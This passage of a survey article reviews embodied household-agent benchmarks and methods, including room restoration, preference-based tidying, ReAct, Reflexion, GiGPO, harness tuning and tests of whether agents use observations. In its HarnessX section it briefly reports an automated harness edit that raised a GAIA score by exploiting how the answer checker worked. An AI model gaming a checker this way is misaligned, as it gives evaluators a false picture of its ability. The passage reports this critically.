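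TIDEE has the highest completion rate, but its "open-everything" variant deserves some suspicion. If the name is accurate, the agent tries to open every door and drawer it finds. Under RoomR's rules, this corrects the ones in the wrong state and leaves the others unchanged. The completion rate rose almost fivefold, from 2.4% to 11.7%, but probably little of that increase reflects better memory.

Language models greatly raised scores on ALFWorld, but no 2025 or 2026 model appears to have a published result on RoomR's task of restoring a room from memory. The scores above show how far specialized vision systems had come by 2024 and are little evidence of what current language models could do. A walkthrough of up to 250 images would be a demanding test for them.

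Researchers have tested related abilities more recently. *EmbodiedMemory-Bench* (2026) gives an agent recordings of earlier activity in an environment, then sets tasks that require it to remember where objects were, what other people or robots have changed, and which cabinets were locked. *Endogenous and Exogenous Memory for World Action Models* (2026) tests restoration on a much smaller scale, with real robot arms. A person rearranges three coloured blocks among their slots, and the robot has to restore the original order and then hold still. It can fail by restoring the order and then continuing to move the blocks, which puts them out of order again. The paper's method had the best results of those tested. Without one of its two forms of memory, it succeeded in 22 of 30 trials.

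### Moving furniture to match a plan

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Scene Rearrangement Planning*, removed the need to remember the goal. Their benchmark, ESRP-Bench, shows the agent a top-down picture of the target layout throughout the episode. The agent has to move one to six pieces of furniture to match the picture, using a camera that shows the room from its own position. It isn't given a map or its location, so the difficulty is working out how its view of the room corresponds to the picture.

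Chen and colleagues' benchmark has 5,495 furnished rooms and runs in OmniGibson. They took professionally designed layouts as the targets and had a simulated robot push the furniture out of place at random. Reversing the robot's movements gives a solution, which they use as a training example. Picking up is automatic within one metre, but the simulator blocks any movement that would cause a collision. A piece counts as correctly placed if its floor outline and the target's have an intersection over union above 0.3, so a cabinet can be off by just over half its width and still count.

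One baseline is a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-2B, which writes a short piece of reasoning before each action. The comparison also includes an agent trained by reinforcement learning, another trained by imitation, and a planning program with access to the complete state of the room.

| Agent | All rooms | One item | Two or three items | Four to six items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 20.2% | 33.3% | 0.5% | 0% |
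| Imitation | 19.1% | 29.4% | 0.9% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 17.6% | 27.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Planner with full information | 30.2% | 35.7% | 22.4% | 0% |

The vision-language model never completed a room with more than one item to move. In two thirds of its episodes, it picked something up but failed to put it in the right place. Only 12% of episodes ended without it reaching any furniture. On average, the furniture ended up 2% closer to its targets than it had been at the start.

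Chen and colleagues then replaced the model with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which completed 23.0% of the rooms, more than either trained agent. Both models are small and inexpensive, so the test doesn't show how the strongest models of 2026 would do. The improvement from one small model to another suggests a stronger one might do considerably better.

The planner failed in almost two thirds of the rooms with only one item, where there is no order to plan, so the difficulty of planning a long series of moves can't fully explain its results. Chen and colleagues take its failure in the hardest rooms as evidence that such planning is difficult even with perfect perception. But the planner searches positions five centimetres apart and 64 directions, about 410,000 combinations in a room four metres square, and gives up after 1,000 iterations. It may often have stopped before finding a route that existed.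 If so, 30% is a poor estimate of what an agent with perfect vision could achieve.

### Tidying with no stated goal

*EmbodiedCLBench* (2026) uses "restoration" in a different sense. In its "Household State Restoration" category, the agent has to leave a room tidy, ready for use and not wasting energy, without first seeing the room in that state. The agent has to infer what counts as tidy, and the benchmark needs a way to check whether it is right.

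Housekeep, a 2022 benchmark, uses human judgments of where objects belong. The agent enters a simulated home where some objects are out of place, and nobody tells it which ones or where they should go. *Task Planning for Object Rearrangement in Multi-room Environments* reports that the data cover 268 types of object, 12 rooms and 32 types of receptacle. Ten people judged each combination of object, room and receptacle, such as a mug in a kitchen cabinet. Each person ranked the cabinet among the correct places for the mug, ranked it among the places where a misplaced mug might turn up, or left it unranked as implausible.

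Each location's score is then the average of 1 divided by the rank each person gave it. This can produce odd results when people disagree. Suppose half of them rank the cabinet first for mugs and the other half rank it fourth. Its score is (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625. If everyone ranks an open shelf second, the shelf scores 0.5. An agent that follows the scores will choose the cabinet, although half the people prefer the shelf and the other half rank it second.

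In *Task Planning for Object Rearrangement in Multi-room Environments*, the agent uses the same judgments to search for objects it hasn't found yet, so the paper combines the correct and misplaced categories into one, "probable". A sofa is a sensible place to look for a mug, even though the mug doesn't belong there.

TIDEE, also from 2022, learned what a normal room looks like. It judges whether an object is out of place from the object's appearance and descriptions of how it relates to its surroundings. A second component suggests where the object could go, and a third searches the room for that place. P S and colleagues explain that for RoomR, the system instead stores the goal state. The two tasks can conflict. If a RoomR goal state has toilet paper on the floor, a system that had learned to tidy would try to pick it up.

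Language models also have general knowledge of where things belong. *From Vague Instructions to Task Plans* (2025) gave three older GPT models the request "Can you help me tidy up the room?" in five AI2-THOR living rooms, and measured how many rounds of feedback they needed to write code that ran without errors. This is a useful test of whether a model can turn a vague request into actions, but it doesn't measure whether objects end up where their owner would look for them.

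### Why people disagree about what is tidy

*RoboTidy* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists four reasons to put an object in a particular place: its material or size, its function, safety, and hygiene. These reasons often support different places for the same object. A kitchen knife could reasonably go in an open block beside the chopping board, where people use it, or in a closed drawer because there are children in the house.

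Common sense can achieve only so much because households keep the same things in different places. Suppose six out of ten households hang their mugs on hooks and the other four keep them in a cabinet. An agent that relies only on what is typical can satisfy at most six of the ten. A larger model with a better understanding of typical homes would still get the other four wrong. To do better, an agent needs information about the particular household.

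TidyBot infers where a user wants things to go, using a few examples of where they have put objects before. A language model summarizes the examples as a rule, and an image classifier decides which part of the rule applies to each new object. A user might keep a wine glass and a porcelain cup in a high cabinet, and a plastic beaker and a lunch box in a low drawer. The model might produce the rule that breakable things go high and plastic things go low. But the same four examples also fit the rule that adults' things go high and children's things go low. A child's porcelain bowl would go high under the first rule and low under the second, so the model would need more examples to choose between them.

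Sun and colleagues tested TidyBot and three other methods on their own benchmark, RoboTidy, which has 500 simulated household scenes. They decided in advance which containers were acceptable for each object. Where there were several, they also chose a preferred one, but any acceptable container counted as correct. Each method chose from the two to five containers in the scene, with either no examples or two examples per container.

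| Method | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, comparing object names | 75.1% | 80.6% |
| CLIP, comparing object names | 81.9% | 85.6% |
| TidyBot | 90.7% | 85.7% |
| RoboTidy's own method, using Qwen2.5-VL | 92.7% | 94.6% |

Examples made TidyBot worse on average, which is surprising for a method designed to learn from them. The whole decline came from bedrooms, where its accuracy fell from 89.3% to 71.9%, while it improved slightly in kitchens and living rooms. Sun and colleagues say that TidyBot lacks robustness in complex environments, but they don't explain why examples lowered its accuracy in bedrooms. The model may have inferred the wrong rule from the examples.

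The high scores also partly reflect how the test defines a correct answer. There are so few containers to choose from, and sometimes more than one acceptable answer, that a guess would often be correct. The largest version of Qwen2.5-VL that Sun and colleagues compared has 144 times as many parameters as the smallest, but when given no examples, it scored only 1.4 points higher, which is less than the variation between runs. The test may be too easy to show much difference between good models.

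Scores are much lower on PARSEC, which tests tidying to a user's preferences. *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (2026) reports that in unfamiliar types of environment, the best method placed 61% of objects correctly and a version of TidyBot placed 44%. The two benchmarks differ in other ways too, so the lower scores on PARSEC can't be attributed to personal preferences alone. But they fit the expectation that finding an acceptable place is easier than finding the place a particular person would choose.

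Another option is to ask people to judge the result afterwards. Cao, Mckenna and colleagues (2025) did this in *Learn from the Past* for a robot arm that arranges objects on a table. One of their example instructions, to put the pepper far away from the ice cream, has no single correct answer a designer could write down beforehand. Human raters can accept any sensible arrangement, but their ratings are slow to collect, and another group might rate the same table differently.

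A language model isn't always necessary for learning someone's preferences. The best method on PARSEC first uses a small model trained on examples of personal preferences, then uses a language model for 23% of objects. The small model alone placed 59% of objects correctly, two percentage points fewer than the combination, and took about a tenth of a second per scene on an ordinary processor.

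## How language models are prompted and trained to act in the kitchen

A language model's training text describes many kitchens but rarely includes the commands that a household simulator accepts. The first researchers to use language models as agents changed only the prompt. Later researchers trained the models on household episodes. Some of the best results of 2026 come from adding a planner or a better harness to an unchanged model.

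### Prompting

The simplest method is to ask for a complete plan before the agent moves. *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (2022) tested this with GPT-3, Codex and several open models, without further training. The models wrote sensible plans for many household tasks, but often worded the steps in ways the simulator couldn't execute. A second model replaced each step with the permitted action closest in meaning, so "rinse the mug" might become "wash mug". But because the plan is written in advance, the agent can't adapt it to what it finds, such as an empty cabinet where the mug was supposed to be.

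SayCan, the method in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022), chooses one step at a time and takes the robot's surroundings into account. The robot starts with a fixed set of learned skills, such as finding or picking up a particular object. The language model estimates how well each skill fits as the next step, and a value function estimates the chance that the skill will work from where the robot is now. The robot carries out the skill with the highest product:

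score(skill) = p(skill is a useful next step | instruction) × p(skill succeeds | current state).

Suppose the robot is told to fetch a sponge, and no sponge is in view. The language model might score "pick up the sponge" at 0.6 and "find a sponge" at 0.3, while the value functions score them at 0.1 and 0.9. The products are 0.06 and 0.27, so the robot looks for the sponge first. Switching to a better language model improved the robot's performance without any change to its skills. But the method can only choose among skills the robot already has, and it depends on accurate estimates of whether they will work.

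At each step, *ReAct* lets the agent output either an action that the environment accepts or a thought, which can be any text. A thought changes nothing in the kitchen and returns no observation, but it becomes part of the model's input for later steps. A thought might divide the task into stages, record which stage the agent has finished, or list likely places for a pepper shaker.

For each ALFWorld task type, ReAct used three solved games with written thoughts and put two of them in each prompt. All six ordered pairs were tested with Google's PaLM-540B. Success on the 134 unseen games averaged 57% across the six prompts and ranged from 48% to 71%. The same examples without thoughts reached 45% at best, and BUTLER, the 2020 imitation agent, reached 37% when trained separately for each task type. When the thoughts covered only the state of the room and what remained to be done, the best prompt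 reached 53%. Later papers usually cite ReAct's 71%, but the average is a better guide to what a newly written prompt would achieve.

*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes this explanation for the scores. It attributes them to the close similarity between the prompt's examples and the test task, rather than to the alternation of thoughts and actions or the content of the thoughts. Small changes to the examples, such as replacing words with synonyms, could lower performance. ReAct's design makes this similarity likely, because an agent that has to heat a potato is given two solved heating games in its prompt. The agent still has to search a new room, but it doesn't have to work out the order of the main steps.

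*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) gave a ReAct agent more than one attempt at each game. After a failure, the model writes a note about what went wrong, and the prompt for the next attempt includes up to three recent notes. A simple rule marks an attempt as failed if the agent repeats the same action with the same result for more than three cycles or takes more than 30 actions. The notes eliminated almost all cases of one common mistake, in which the agent acted as if it held an object that it had never picked up.

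With GPT-3 and the notes, the agent solved 130 of the 134 games (97.0%) within twelve rounds of attempts. A comparison agent that retried without notes stopped improving around the sixth or seventh round. Shinn and colleagues report a 22-point advantage, which puts the comparison agent at about 75%. This is good evidence that the notes help. But the 97% counts a game as solved if any attempt succeeds, and each new attempt starts in the same room. If the agent finds the mug on a shelf and then fails for another reason, its note about the shelf will still be correct next time.

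### Imitating solved episodes

Prompting leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Imitation learning adjusts them so that the model becomes more likely to produce the expert's next action. For a demonstration with goal g, observations o and expert outputs y, training minimizes

−Σ_t log π(y_t | g, o₁, y₁, …, o_t),

where y_t contains the action and, in some versions, a written reason for it. *ReAct* mentions an early example, in which Micheli and Fleuret trained the small model GPT-2 on 3,553 ALFWorld tasks and did much better than BUTLER.

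The expert can also be another trained agent, rather than a person or a hand-written program. For one of its two test environments, *Think Twice, Act Once* collected 10,000 episodes from an agent that had learned by trial and error, and discarded the less than 3% that failed. OpenAI's o3 model then wrote a reason for every action, and the researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small vision-language model, to produce both the reasons and the actions. Because o3 added these plausible explanations afterwards, they may not reflect how the original agent chose its actions.

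Discarding failures also removes examples of making mistakes and recovering from them. BUTLER's training included such examples, but it needed an expert that could respond during training. A fixed collection of demonstrations can't provide that.

### One reward for a whole episode

In reinforcement learning, the model acts in the environment and receives a reward for success, so it can find solutions that no expert has demonstrated. An ALFWorld episode can last 50 steps and involve more than 20,000 tokens (pieces of words), but the reward usually comes only at the end. If the agent opens the wrong cabinet twice, goes back for a mug it forgot and eventually succeeds, the reward doesn't show which actions helped, a difficulty known as the credit-assignment problem.

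A common method called GRPO runs the same task several times and compares the results. If attempt τ_i receives total reward R(τ_i), its advantage is

A^E(τ_i) = (R(τ_i) − mean of R over the group) / F,

where F is normally the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose three of eight attempts succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Each successful attempt has an advantage of about 1.29 and each failed one about −0.77. Training makes every action in a successful attempt more likely, including the two useless cabinet visits, and makes every action in a failed attempt less likely, even if only the last one was wrong. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

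Another method, PPO, trains a second network, called a critic, to predict future reward so that it can judge individual actions. But the critic takes extra memory and has to learn to predict accurately. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces GiGPO, which judges individual actions without a critic. Attempts at the same task often pass through the same state, such as being at a particular countertop, and then continue differently. GiGPO compares the actions taken from that shared state, without needing extra attempts.

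GiGPO groups the actions that the agent took from each repeated state, called an anchor state. It then calculates the discounted return of each action,

R_t = Σ_{k=t}^{T} γ^{k−t} r_k,

where r_k is the reward at step k, T is the final step and γ is 0.95, so a success counts for less the longer it takes to arrive. The step-level advantage compares this return with the others in the same group,

A^S(a_t) = (R_t − mean of R over actions from the same state) / F,

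and the total advantage adds the two levels:

A(a_t) = A^E(τ_i) + ω A^S(a_t).

Feng and colleagues set the weight ω to 1 without tuning it.

In this invented example, the task is to clean a mug and put it in a cabinet. In three attempts, the agent reaches the same countertop with the mug in hand. In the first, it goes to the sink and succeeds three steps later. In the second, it goes to the fridge, wanders, and succeeds nine steps later. In the third, it goes to the garbage can and never succeeds. For simplicity, the reward for success is 1 and F is 1 at both levels.

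| Action at the countertop | Discounted return | A^E | A^S | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| go to sink | 0.95³ = 0.86 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| go to fridge | 0.95⁹ = 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| go to garbage can | 0 | −0.67 | −0.50 | −1.16 |

GRPO alone would give the first two actions the same credit, while GiGPO gives more to the trip to the sink. GiGPO can also compare actions within one attempt. If the agent leaves the countertop, wanders and returns to the same state, the action it took on the first visit receives a lower return than the one it took on the second, because the reward was more steps away.

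The model then becomes more likely to take actions with positive advantages and less likely to take those with negative ones. Limits on each update and a penalty for drifting from a reference model keep training stable. In ALFWorld, Feng and colleagues ran 16 tasks at a time with eight attempts at each, gave 10 points for success, and deducted 0.1 for an invalid action.

The comparison of methods used Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters. Results for the trained agents are averages over three training runs.

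| Method | All games | Two-object games |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 14.8% | 3.2% |
| ReAct | 31.2% | 17.6% |
| Reflexion | 42.7% | 23.8% |
| GRPO | 77.6% | 64.7% |
| PPO, with a critic | 80.4% | 68.8% |
| GiGPO | 90.8% | 79.2% |

Training made far more difference than prompting, including for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which went from 4.1% with a plain prompt to 86.7% with GiGPO. The comparison with GRPO is the fairest test of GiGPO because both used the same model, prompt and training settings. GiGPO led by 13 points, which is more than the variation between runs.

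Dividing by the standard deviation can let very hard or very easy tasks dominate an update. If only one of eight attempts succeeds, that attempt's advantage is about 2.6, compared with 1 when half succeed. Similarly, a single failure on a very easy task gets a large negative advantage. Feng and colleagues also tried setting F to 1, which gave a similar overall score of 90.2% and raised success on two-object games to 85.2%.

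The method works well in ALFWorld partly because the game's fixed templates make repeated states easy to find. Over 65% of the step-level groups contained more than one action. Early in training, more than a fifth of the groups contained at least ten actions, because the agent often got stuck in loops. By the end, most contained six to eight, as one would expect if all eight attempts followed much the same efficient route. Finding and comparing the groups added about half a second to each six-minute training iteration.

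With camera images, exact matching would find few repeated states, and GiGPO would become ordinary GRPO. Feng and colleagues suggest matching similar states instead, but that could group a dirty mug with a clean one. Researchers have continued to use GiGPO. For example, *State2State* (2026) trains models on data from the environment before reinforcement learning. It uses GiGPO to test whether this preparation still helps when the reinforcement learning already assigns credit to individual steps.

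### Language Rearrangement and LLaRP

ALFWorld builds its goals from a few templates, so an agent can score well without understanding many kinds of request. *Large Language Models as Generalizable Policies for Embodied Tasks* (Szot, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2024) introduced Language Rearrangement to test a wider range of requests. The benchmark has 150,000 training instructions and 1,000 test instructions for moving objects around simulated homes. The agent sees camera images and chooses high-level skills, such as picking up an object or going to a receptacle.

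Some test instructions reword familiar tasks. Instead of saying "Find an apple and put it away in the fridge", the user might ask for "the round red fruit" or say they are hungry for something sweet and healthy. Other instructions require behaviour that the agent wasn't trained on, such as moving every apple in the house, or putting an apple in the fridge if the fridge is open and on the table otherwise.

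Szot and colleagues' agent, LLaRP, dates from 2023 and changes relatively little of the model. They removed the layers through which a language model receives and produces words, and kept the large network between them frozen. The agent's policy is

π(a_t | o₁, …, o_t, g) = D(ψ(E_T(g), E_V(o₁), …, E_V(o_t))),

where ψ is the frozen language model, E_T converts the instruction into the model's internal representation, E_V does the same for each camera image, and D converts the result into probabilities for the available actions. Reinforcement learning trained only D and the part of E_V that connects a frozen image encoder to the language model. Because D chooses from a fixed set of actions, the agent can't misspell a command.

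LLaRP completed 42% of the 1,000 unseen tasks, compared with 25% for an agent built on an LSTM, an older kind of neural network, and 22% for language models without task-specific training. LLaRP did better than the alternatives on both reworded instructions and new kinds of behaviour. This suggests that the agent could use the frozen model's knowledge of language to choose actions.

In 2026, *Think Twice, Act Once* used this benchmark to test a method that checks actions before the agent carries them out. At each step, the agent proposes N actions. A second model, the verifier, assesses each proposal M times, each time writing an explanation and giving a verdict of 1 for "correct" or 0 for "incorrect". The agent takes the action with the highest average verdict. The average success rate rose from 65% to 71%, but only after the verifier was trained on artificial mistakes, such as fetching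 an apple instead of a banana or trying to pick up a tennis racket before finding it. Using an ordinary vision-language model as the verifier made no difference.

The 71% isn't directly comparable with LLaRP's 42%, because the 2026 test has eight categories of 100 instructions each, while the original had 1,000 tasks. The same method raised success from 44% to 49% on a version of ALFRED, but that test has only 300 instructions, so it is weaker evidence on its own.

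Other work addresses the case where every attempt fails and GRPO has nothing to learn from. In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2026), the model writes a short strategy before each action. Strategies are sampled more randomly than actions, so that eight attempts might search eight different places instead of rewording one plan. In some attempts, the model is also shown a strategy that failed earlier and told to write one that avoids its flaws. This is similar to Reflexion, except that the model needs the failed strategies only during training. The method did better than other reinforcement-learning methods in all four test environments, including Language Rearrangement. There, however, the agent received text about its surroundings instead of images, so its results aren't directly comparable with LLaRP's.

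### Adding a symbolic planner

*Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (August 2026) doesn't change the model's parameters and divides the work into two phases. In the first, a vision-language model searches the room for the objects named in the goal. It proposes facts, such as "the apple is in the fridge", and can use common sense to choose where to look next. A separate program records a fact about an object's location only when several viewpoints or a successful interaction support it.

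In the second phase, a language model plans from these facts under a complete set of rules for the simulator. The model writes its plan token by token, and at each point the program blocks every token that could not continue a currently possible action. If s is the state, u is the part of the action written so far and v is a possible next token, the probabilities become

p′(v | s, u) ∝ p(v | u) × 1[v can continue a possible action],

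where the last factor is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. This resembles SayCan's product, with a definite rule in place of an estimated chance of success. If the agent's hand is full, for example, the model can't write a command to pick something up.

A sequence of possible actions may still lead nowhere, so the program also searches through alternative plans. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly extends partial plans and spends more effort on the promising ones. At each branch, it chooses the token with the highest value of

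Q + c × p′ × √N / (1 + n).

Q is the estimated value of the branch, N is the number of times the search has reached this point, n is the number of times it has chosen this token, and c sets how much it explores. A plan that reaches the goal earns a reward. Other plans lose points for their length and for their estimated distance from the goal.

With Qwen3.5 models of 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, the agent solved 90.3%, 97.8% and 95.5% of the 134 unseen ALFWorld games, respectively. The two larger models differed by only three games. When the 27-billion-parameter model chose each action directly from an image, it solved 26.9%. The researchers also used this model to test each part of the planning phase, always starting from the facts collected in the first phase.

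| Planning method | VirtualHome | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes the plan directly | 61.0% | 15.4% |
| Model reasons at length first | 59.0% | 16.9% |
| Only possible actions, no search | 98.5% | 32.3% |
| Search, without the restriction | 99.0% | 29.2% |
| Search and restriction together | 99.0% | 95.5% |

Either addition was enough in VirtualHome, but ALFWorld needed both, probably because its plans are longer and involve more choices between similar objects and receptacles. Most remaining failures happened before planning began. The agent missed a goal object or recorded it in the wrong place in about 4.5% of ALFWorld games, for example when a fork blended into a tabletop.

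These results show that perception and planning are easier to get right separately, but the agent gets a lot of help from a hand-written PDDL model that supplies the rules and a parser that supplies the goal in formal terms. A new kitchen with unknown rules would first need a new model. The table also doesn't include a conventional planner without a language model. Given the rules, goal and relevant facts, such a planner could probably solve many of these games, so the 95.5% doesn't show how much the language model contributes to the planning.

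### Improving the harness

*HarnessX* (June 2026) notes that the harness affects a model's score and that people usually write it by hand. It presents a system in which Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly edits the harness of another model, leaving that model unchanged. Claude Opus 4.6 reads logs of the agent's episodes, identifies recurring failures and proposes changes to the prompts, tools, memory or control rules. The system keeps a change only if it passes a fixed test.

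| Model playing ALFWorld | Original harness | Best harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.6% | 94.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.9% | 97.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 53.0% | 97.0% |

The weakest model improved the most and matched the others in the end. This suggests that many of its failures were recurring errors that a harness can correct, rather than the result of an inability to plan such short tasks.

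Each agent had two attempts per game and needed only one success, which raises all the figures. If the two attempts are independent, an agent that fails both in 3% of games has a single-attempt success rate between 83%, if every game is equally difficult, and 97%, if it always fails the same few games. By the same calculation, Qwen3.5-9B's original single-attempt rate was between 31% and 53%, so having two attempts can't alone explain its improvement.

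A more serious problem is that the system improved the harness on the same 134 games used for the final score, and *HarnessX* reports the best round. Some of the edits may help only with those games. On GAIA, a question-answering benchmark, one edit raised the score partly by exploiting patterns in how the checking program accepted answers. *HarnessX* doesn't test its harnesses on new tasks, so the results show how far a harness can be fitted to ALFWorld, but not how much of the gain would carry over to other kitchens.

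### Running the agents on a desktop computer

Whether a model can run locally matters for a home robot. *Cloud vs. Local Multimodal Models for Embodied Task Planning* (Benke, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, tested seven open models on a desktop computer with two consumer graphics cards and two more on remote servers. Across all nine models, the agents solved 816 of 1,020 ALFWorld episodes (80.0%). The local models solved 658 of their 840 episodes (78.3%).

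Each model had to act by calling tools that matched ALFWorld's commands, rather than typing commands freely. In early trials, smaller models had often chosen a sensible action but written it in the wrong format. The tools almost eliminated this problem, and only one episode ended because of repeated invalid calls. When ALFWorld returned "Nothing happens", the harness added a warning not to repeat the same command.

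Qwen3.6-27B solved all 60 of its text episodes, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which activates only part of its network for each token, solved 59. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B typically took 1.3 seconds per action and used 1.4 watt-hours of graphics-card energy per solved episode, compared with 5.0 watt-hours for Qwen3.6-27B. Gemma-4-12B solved 12 text episodes and ran out of time in 47, because the harness ended an episode if one response took more than two minutes. Its score therefore mainly reflects how slowly it responded on this computer. Without Gemma-4-12B, the overall success rate would be 86.8%.

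The local models solved 81.0% of episodes with text alone and 75.7% when a camera image was added. The text already named the relevant objects, so the image added little information. This comparison doesn't show how well the models would do with images alone.

The 1,020 episodes come from only six games, set in two rooms. Each model played each game ten times in each mode. Benke chose games known to be solvable, with expert solutions of four to nine actions. Repeated play gives a good estimate of how reliably a model solves these six games, but it doesn't show how the model would do on the other 128 unseen games. One difficult game can also have a large effect on the overall results. Models succeeded in only 50% of attempts to examine a bowl under a lamp, although the expert solution takes four actions.

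### Which ALFWorld scores are comparable?

The best-known ALFWorld scores come from quite different tests.

| System and model | Score | Attempts | Help the agent receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, PaLM-540B (2022) | 57% average, 71% with the best prompt | one | two solved games of the same type |
| Reflexion, GPT-3 (2023) | 97.0% | up to twelve | solved games and notes from earlier attempts |
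| GiGPO, Qwen2.5-7B (2025) | 90.8% | one | training on ALFWorld and a list of possible actions |
| HarnessX, GPT-5.4 (2026) | 97.8% | two | a harness tuned on the test games |
| Benke, Qwen3.6-27B (2026) | 100% on six games | ten, all counted | command templates and warnings after failed actions |
| *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents*, Qwen3.5-9B (2026) | 97.8% | one | formal goal, rules and a search program, but images instead of text |

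The list of possible actions can matter as much as the training, since the models that Chen and Chen tested solved nothing without the list. Feng and colleagues' prompt includes only the last two steps, while Benke's includes the whole episode, so forgetting a cabinet is a problem only in Feng and colleagues' test. Reflexion starts a new attempt after 30 actions, while Feng and colleagues allow 50 and *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* allows 55 interactions. Feng and colleagues report one score for each task type without separating seen from unseen rooms, while *ReAct* and *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* use only the unseen games.

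Results for one model, Qwen3.5-9B, show how large the combined effect can be:

| Set-up | Success |
|---|---|
| Chooses each action from a camera image | 6.0% |
| Same facts as the symbolic planner, but plans in free text | 10.8% |
| Symbolic planner with search | 97.8% |
| HarnessX's original harness, two attempts | 53.0% |
| HarnessX's best harness, two attempts | 97.0% |
| Benke's six games, text only | 90.0% |
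| Benke's six games, text and images | 75.0% |

Benke ran a compressed version of the model, which may have lowered its scores slightly. Even so, the same nine-billion-parameter model can appear nearly useless or nearly perfect at household tasks, depending on the test conditions. A ranking of models by their published ALFWorld scores would therefore mostly reflect differences in those conditions. Comparisons isolate the effect of a method when they come from a single study that gives both agents the same model, action list and number of steps, as in the one where GiGPO scored 90.8% and GRPO 77.6%.

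## Testing whether an agent uses what it observes

Even under identical test conditions, a success rate doesn't show how an agent succeeded. An agent that completes 90% of ALFWorld's games may notice the object it needs when it appears, check that each action worked and change its plan when something goes wrong. Or it may follow a routine that happens to suit these kitchens. In November 2026, Chen and Chen published LOOKOUT, a set of tests designed to distinguish between the two.

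### A script that solves every unseen game

LOOKOUT includes Patrol, the script that cleaned a bowl in ten steps by visiting cabinets in a fixed order. It contains no language model and works as follows:

1. It counts how often the target, such as a bowl, lies in each type of receptacle in the training games, and ranks the receptacle types by that count.
2. It visits the receptacles in the room in that order and opens any that are closed.
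3. At each stop, it checks one fact: whether a bowl is there.
4. When it finds one, it runs a fixed routine for the task type. For a cleaning task, it takes the bowl, cleans it at the sink and puts it in its destination.

Patrol completed all 134 unseen games, in 9.7 steps on average, and 138 of the 140 seen ones. ALFWorld's built-in expert completes 90.3% of the unseen games. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* explains that the expert also searches in order of where each type of object is usually found, so Patrol isn't ahead merely because it knows the likely places. In one of its two failures, the script ran out of steps because it ranked the dining table, where the ladle was, below 27 cabinets.

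Patrol's result shows that an agent can get a perfect score on the unseen games without remembering what it has seen, checking its actions or revising a plan. It doesn't show that language models work like Patrol, because Chen and Chen wrote the routines by hand, while a model has to work them out or learn them.

Results from trained agents also suggest that they rarely fail once they find the target. Dupty and colleagues compared two agents. One found the target in 91.4% of games and completed 89.1%, while the other found it in 96.9% and completed 95.3%. Both therefore completed about 98% of the games in which they found the target, and most of the difference in their completion rates came from searching.

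### How the action list reveals the target

Patrol doesn't need the observation to find the bowl, because the admissible-action list includes "take bowl 1 from cabinet 4" only when the bowl is there. A second version of Patrol, which reads the list but ignores the observations, also completed every unseen game.

To confirm that the list-reading script depended on the list, Chen and Chen added decoys so that the list offered commands for taking the target at every receptacle, whether or not the target was there. The script's completion rate fell from 100% to 18.7%, while the version that reads observations still completed every game.

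Researchers had noticed this kind of leak before language models became dominant in the field. Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht (2021), in *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded*, pointed out that if "unlock box" is a valid command, there must be a locked box. They trained a small neural network on twelve text adventure games, including Zork, and gave it the valid commands at every step. They then replaced all the text with meaningless codes. The network averaged 25% of the maximum score with the codes and 21% with real words. It had trained and played in the same games, so it could memorize which codes led to points. ALFWorld's unseen games prevent that kind of memorization, but an agent still needs very little understanding of language to match the word "bowl" in the goal to "bowl" in the list, as it has to do there.

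Prompts still normally include the list of actions. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (October 2026) prints a prompt in which the list directly follows the observation, with an instruction to choose an action from it.

*Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* measured how much the list matters when the model still receives the general command formats. The experiment trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B. One earned rewards for correctly predicting the next observation, one for predicting an observation from a different moment, and one at random. Each model then played every game 64 times.

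| Model | With the list | Without the list |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.5% | 0.02% |
| Rewarded for correct predictions | 37.3% | 9.0% |
| Rewarded for mismatched predictions | 34.6% | 14.5% |
| Rewarded at random | 30.4% | 14.3% |

The model trained on correct predictions did best of the three with the list and worst without it. A researcher who tested only one of these conditions would therefore draw a misleading conclusion about whether accurate predictions help an agent act.

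### What trained agents do with less information

Chen and Chen tested six open models: two untrained versions of Qwen2.5 and four agents that other researchers had trained from them by reinforcement learning. The strongest, GiGPO-7B, is the published agent that learned by comparing actions taken from the same state. The tests change complete games in several ways:

- **Empty observations:** the prompt contains no observation text, but the action list is accurate.
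- **Decoy list:** the observations are accurate, but the list offers the target at every receptacle.
- **Both:** the agent receives empty observations and the decoy list.
- **Failed actions:** each valid manipulation, such as taking or cleaning an object, has a 30% chance of failing and leaving the room unchanged.
- **Hints:** the task sentence also names a receptacle, either one that holds the target or one that doesn't.

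| Test, unseen games | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5B with PPO | 1.5B with GRPO | 1.5B with GiGPO | Qwen2.5-7B | 7B with GiGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.0% | 50.7% | 60.5% | 79.1% | 18.7% | 91.8% |
| Empty observations | 0.8% | 25.4% | 18.7% | 52.2% | 9.7% | 74.6% |
| Decoy list | 0.8% | 42.5% | 49.3% | 61.2% | 19.4% | 83.6% |
| Both | 0.8% | 9.7% | 6.7% | 25.4% | 8.2% | 23.9% |
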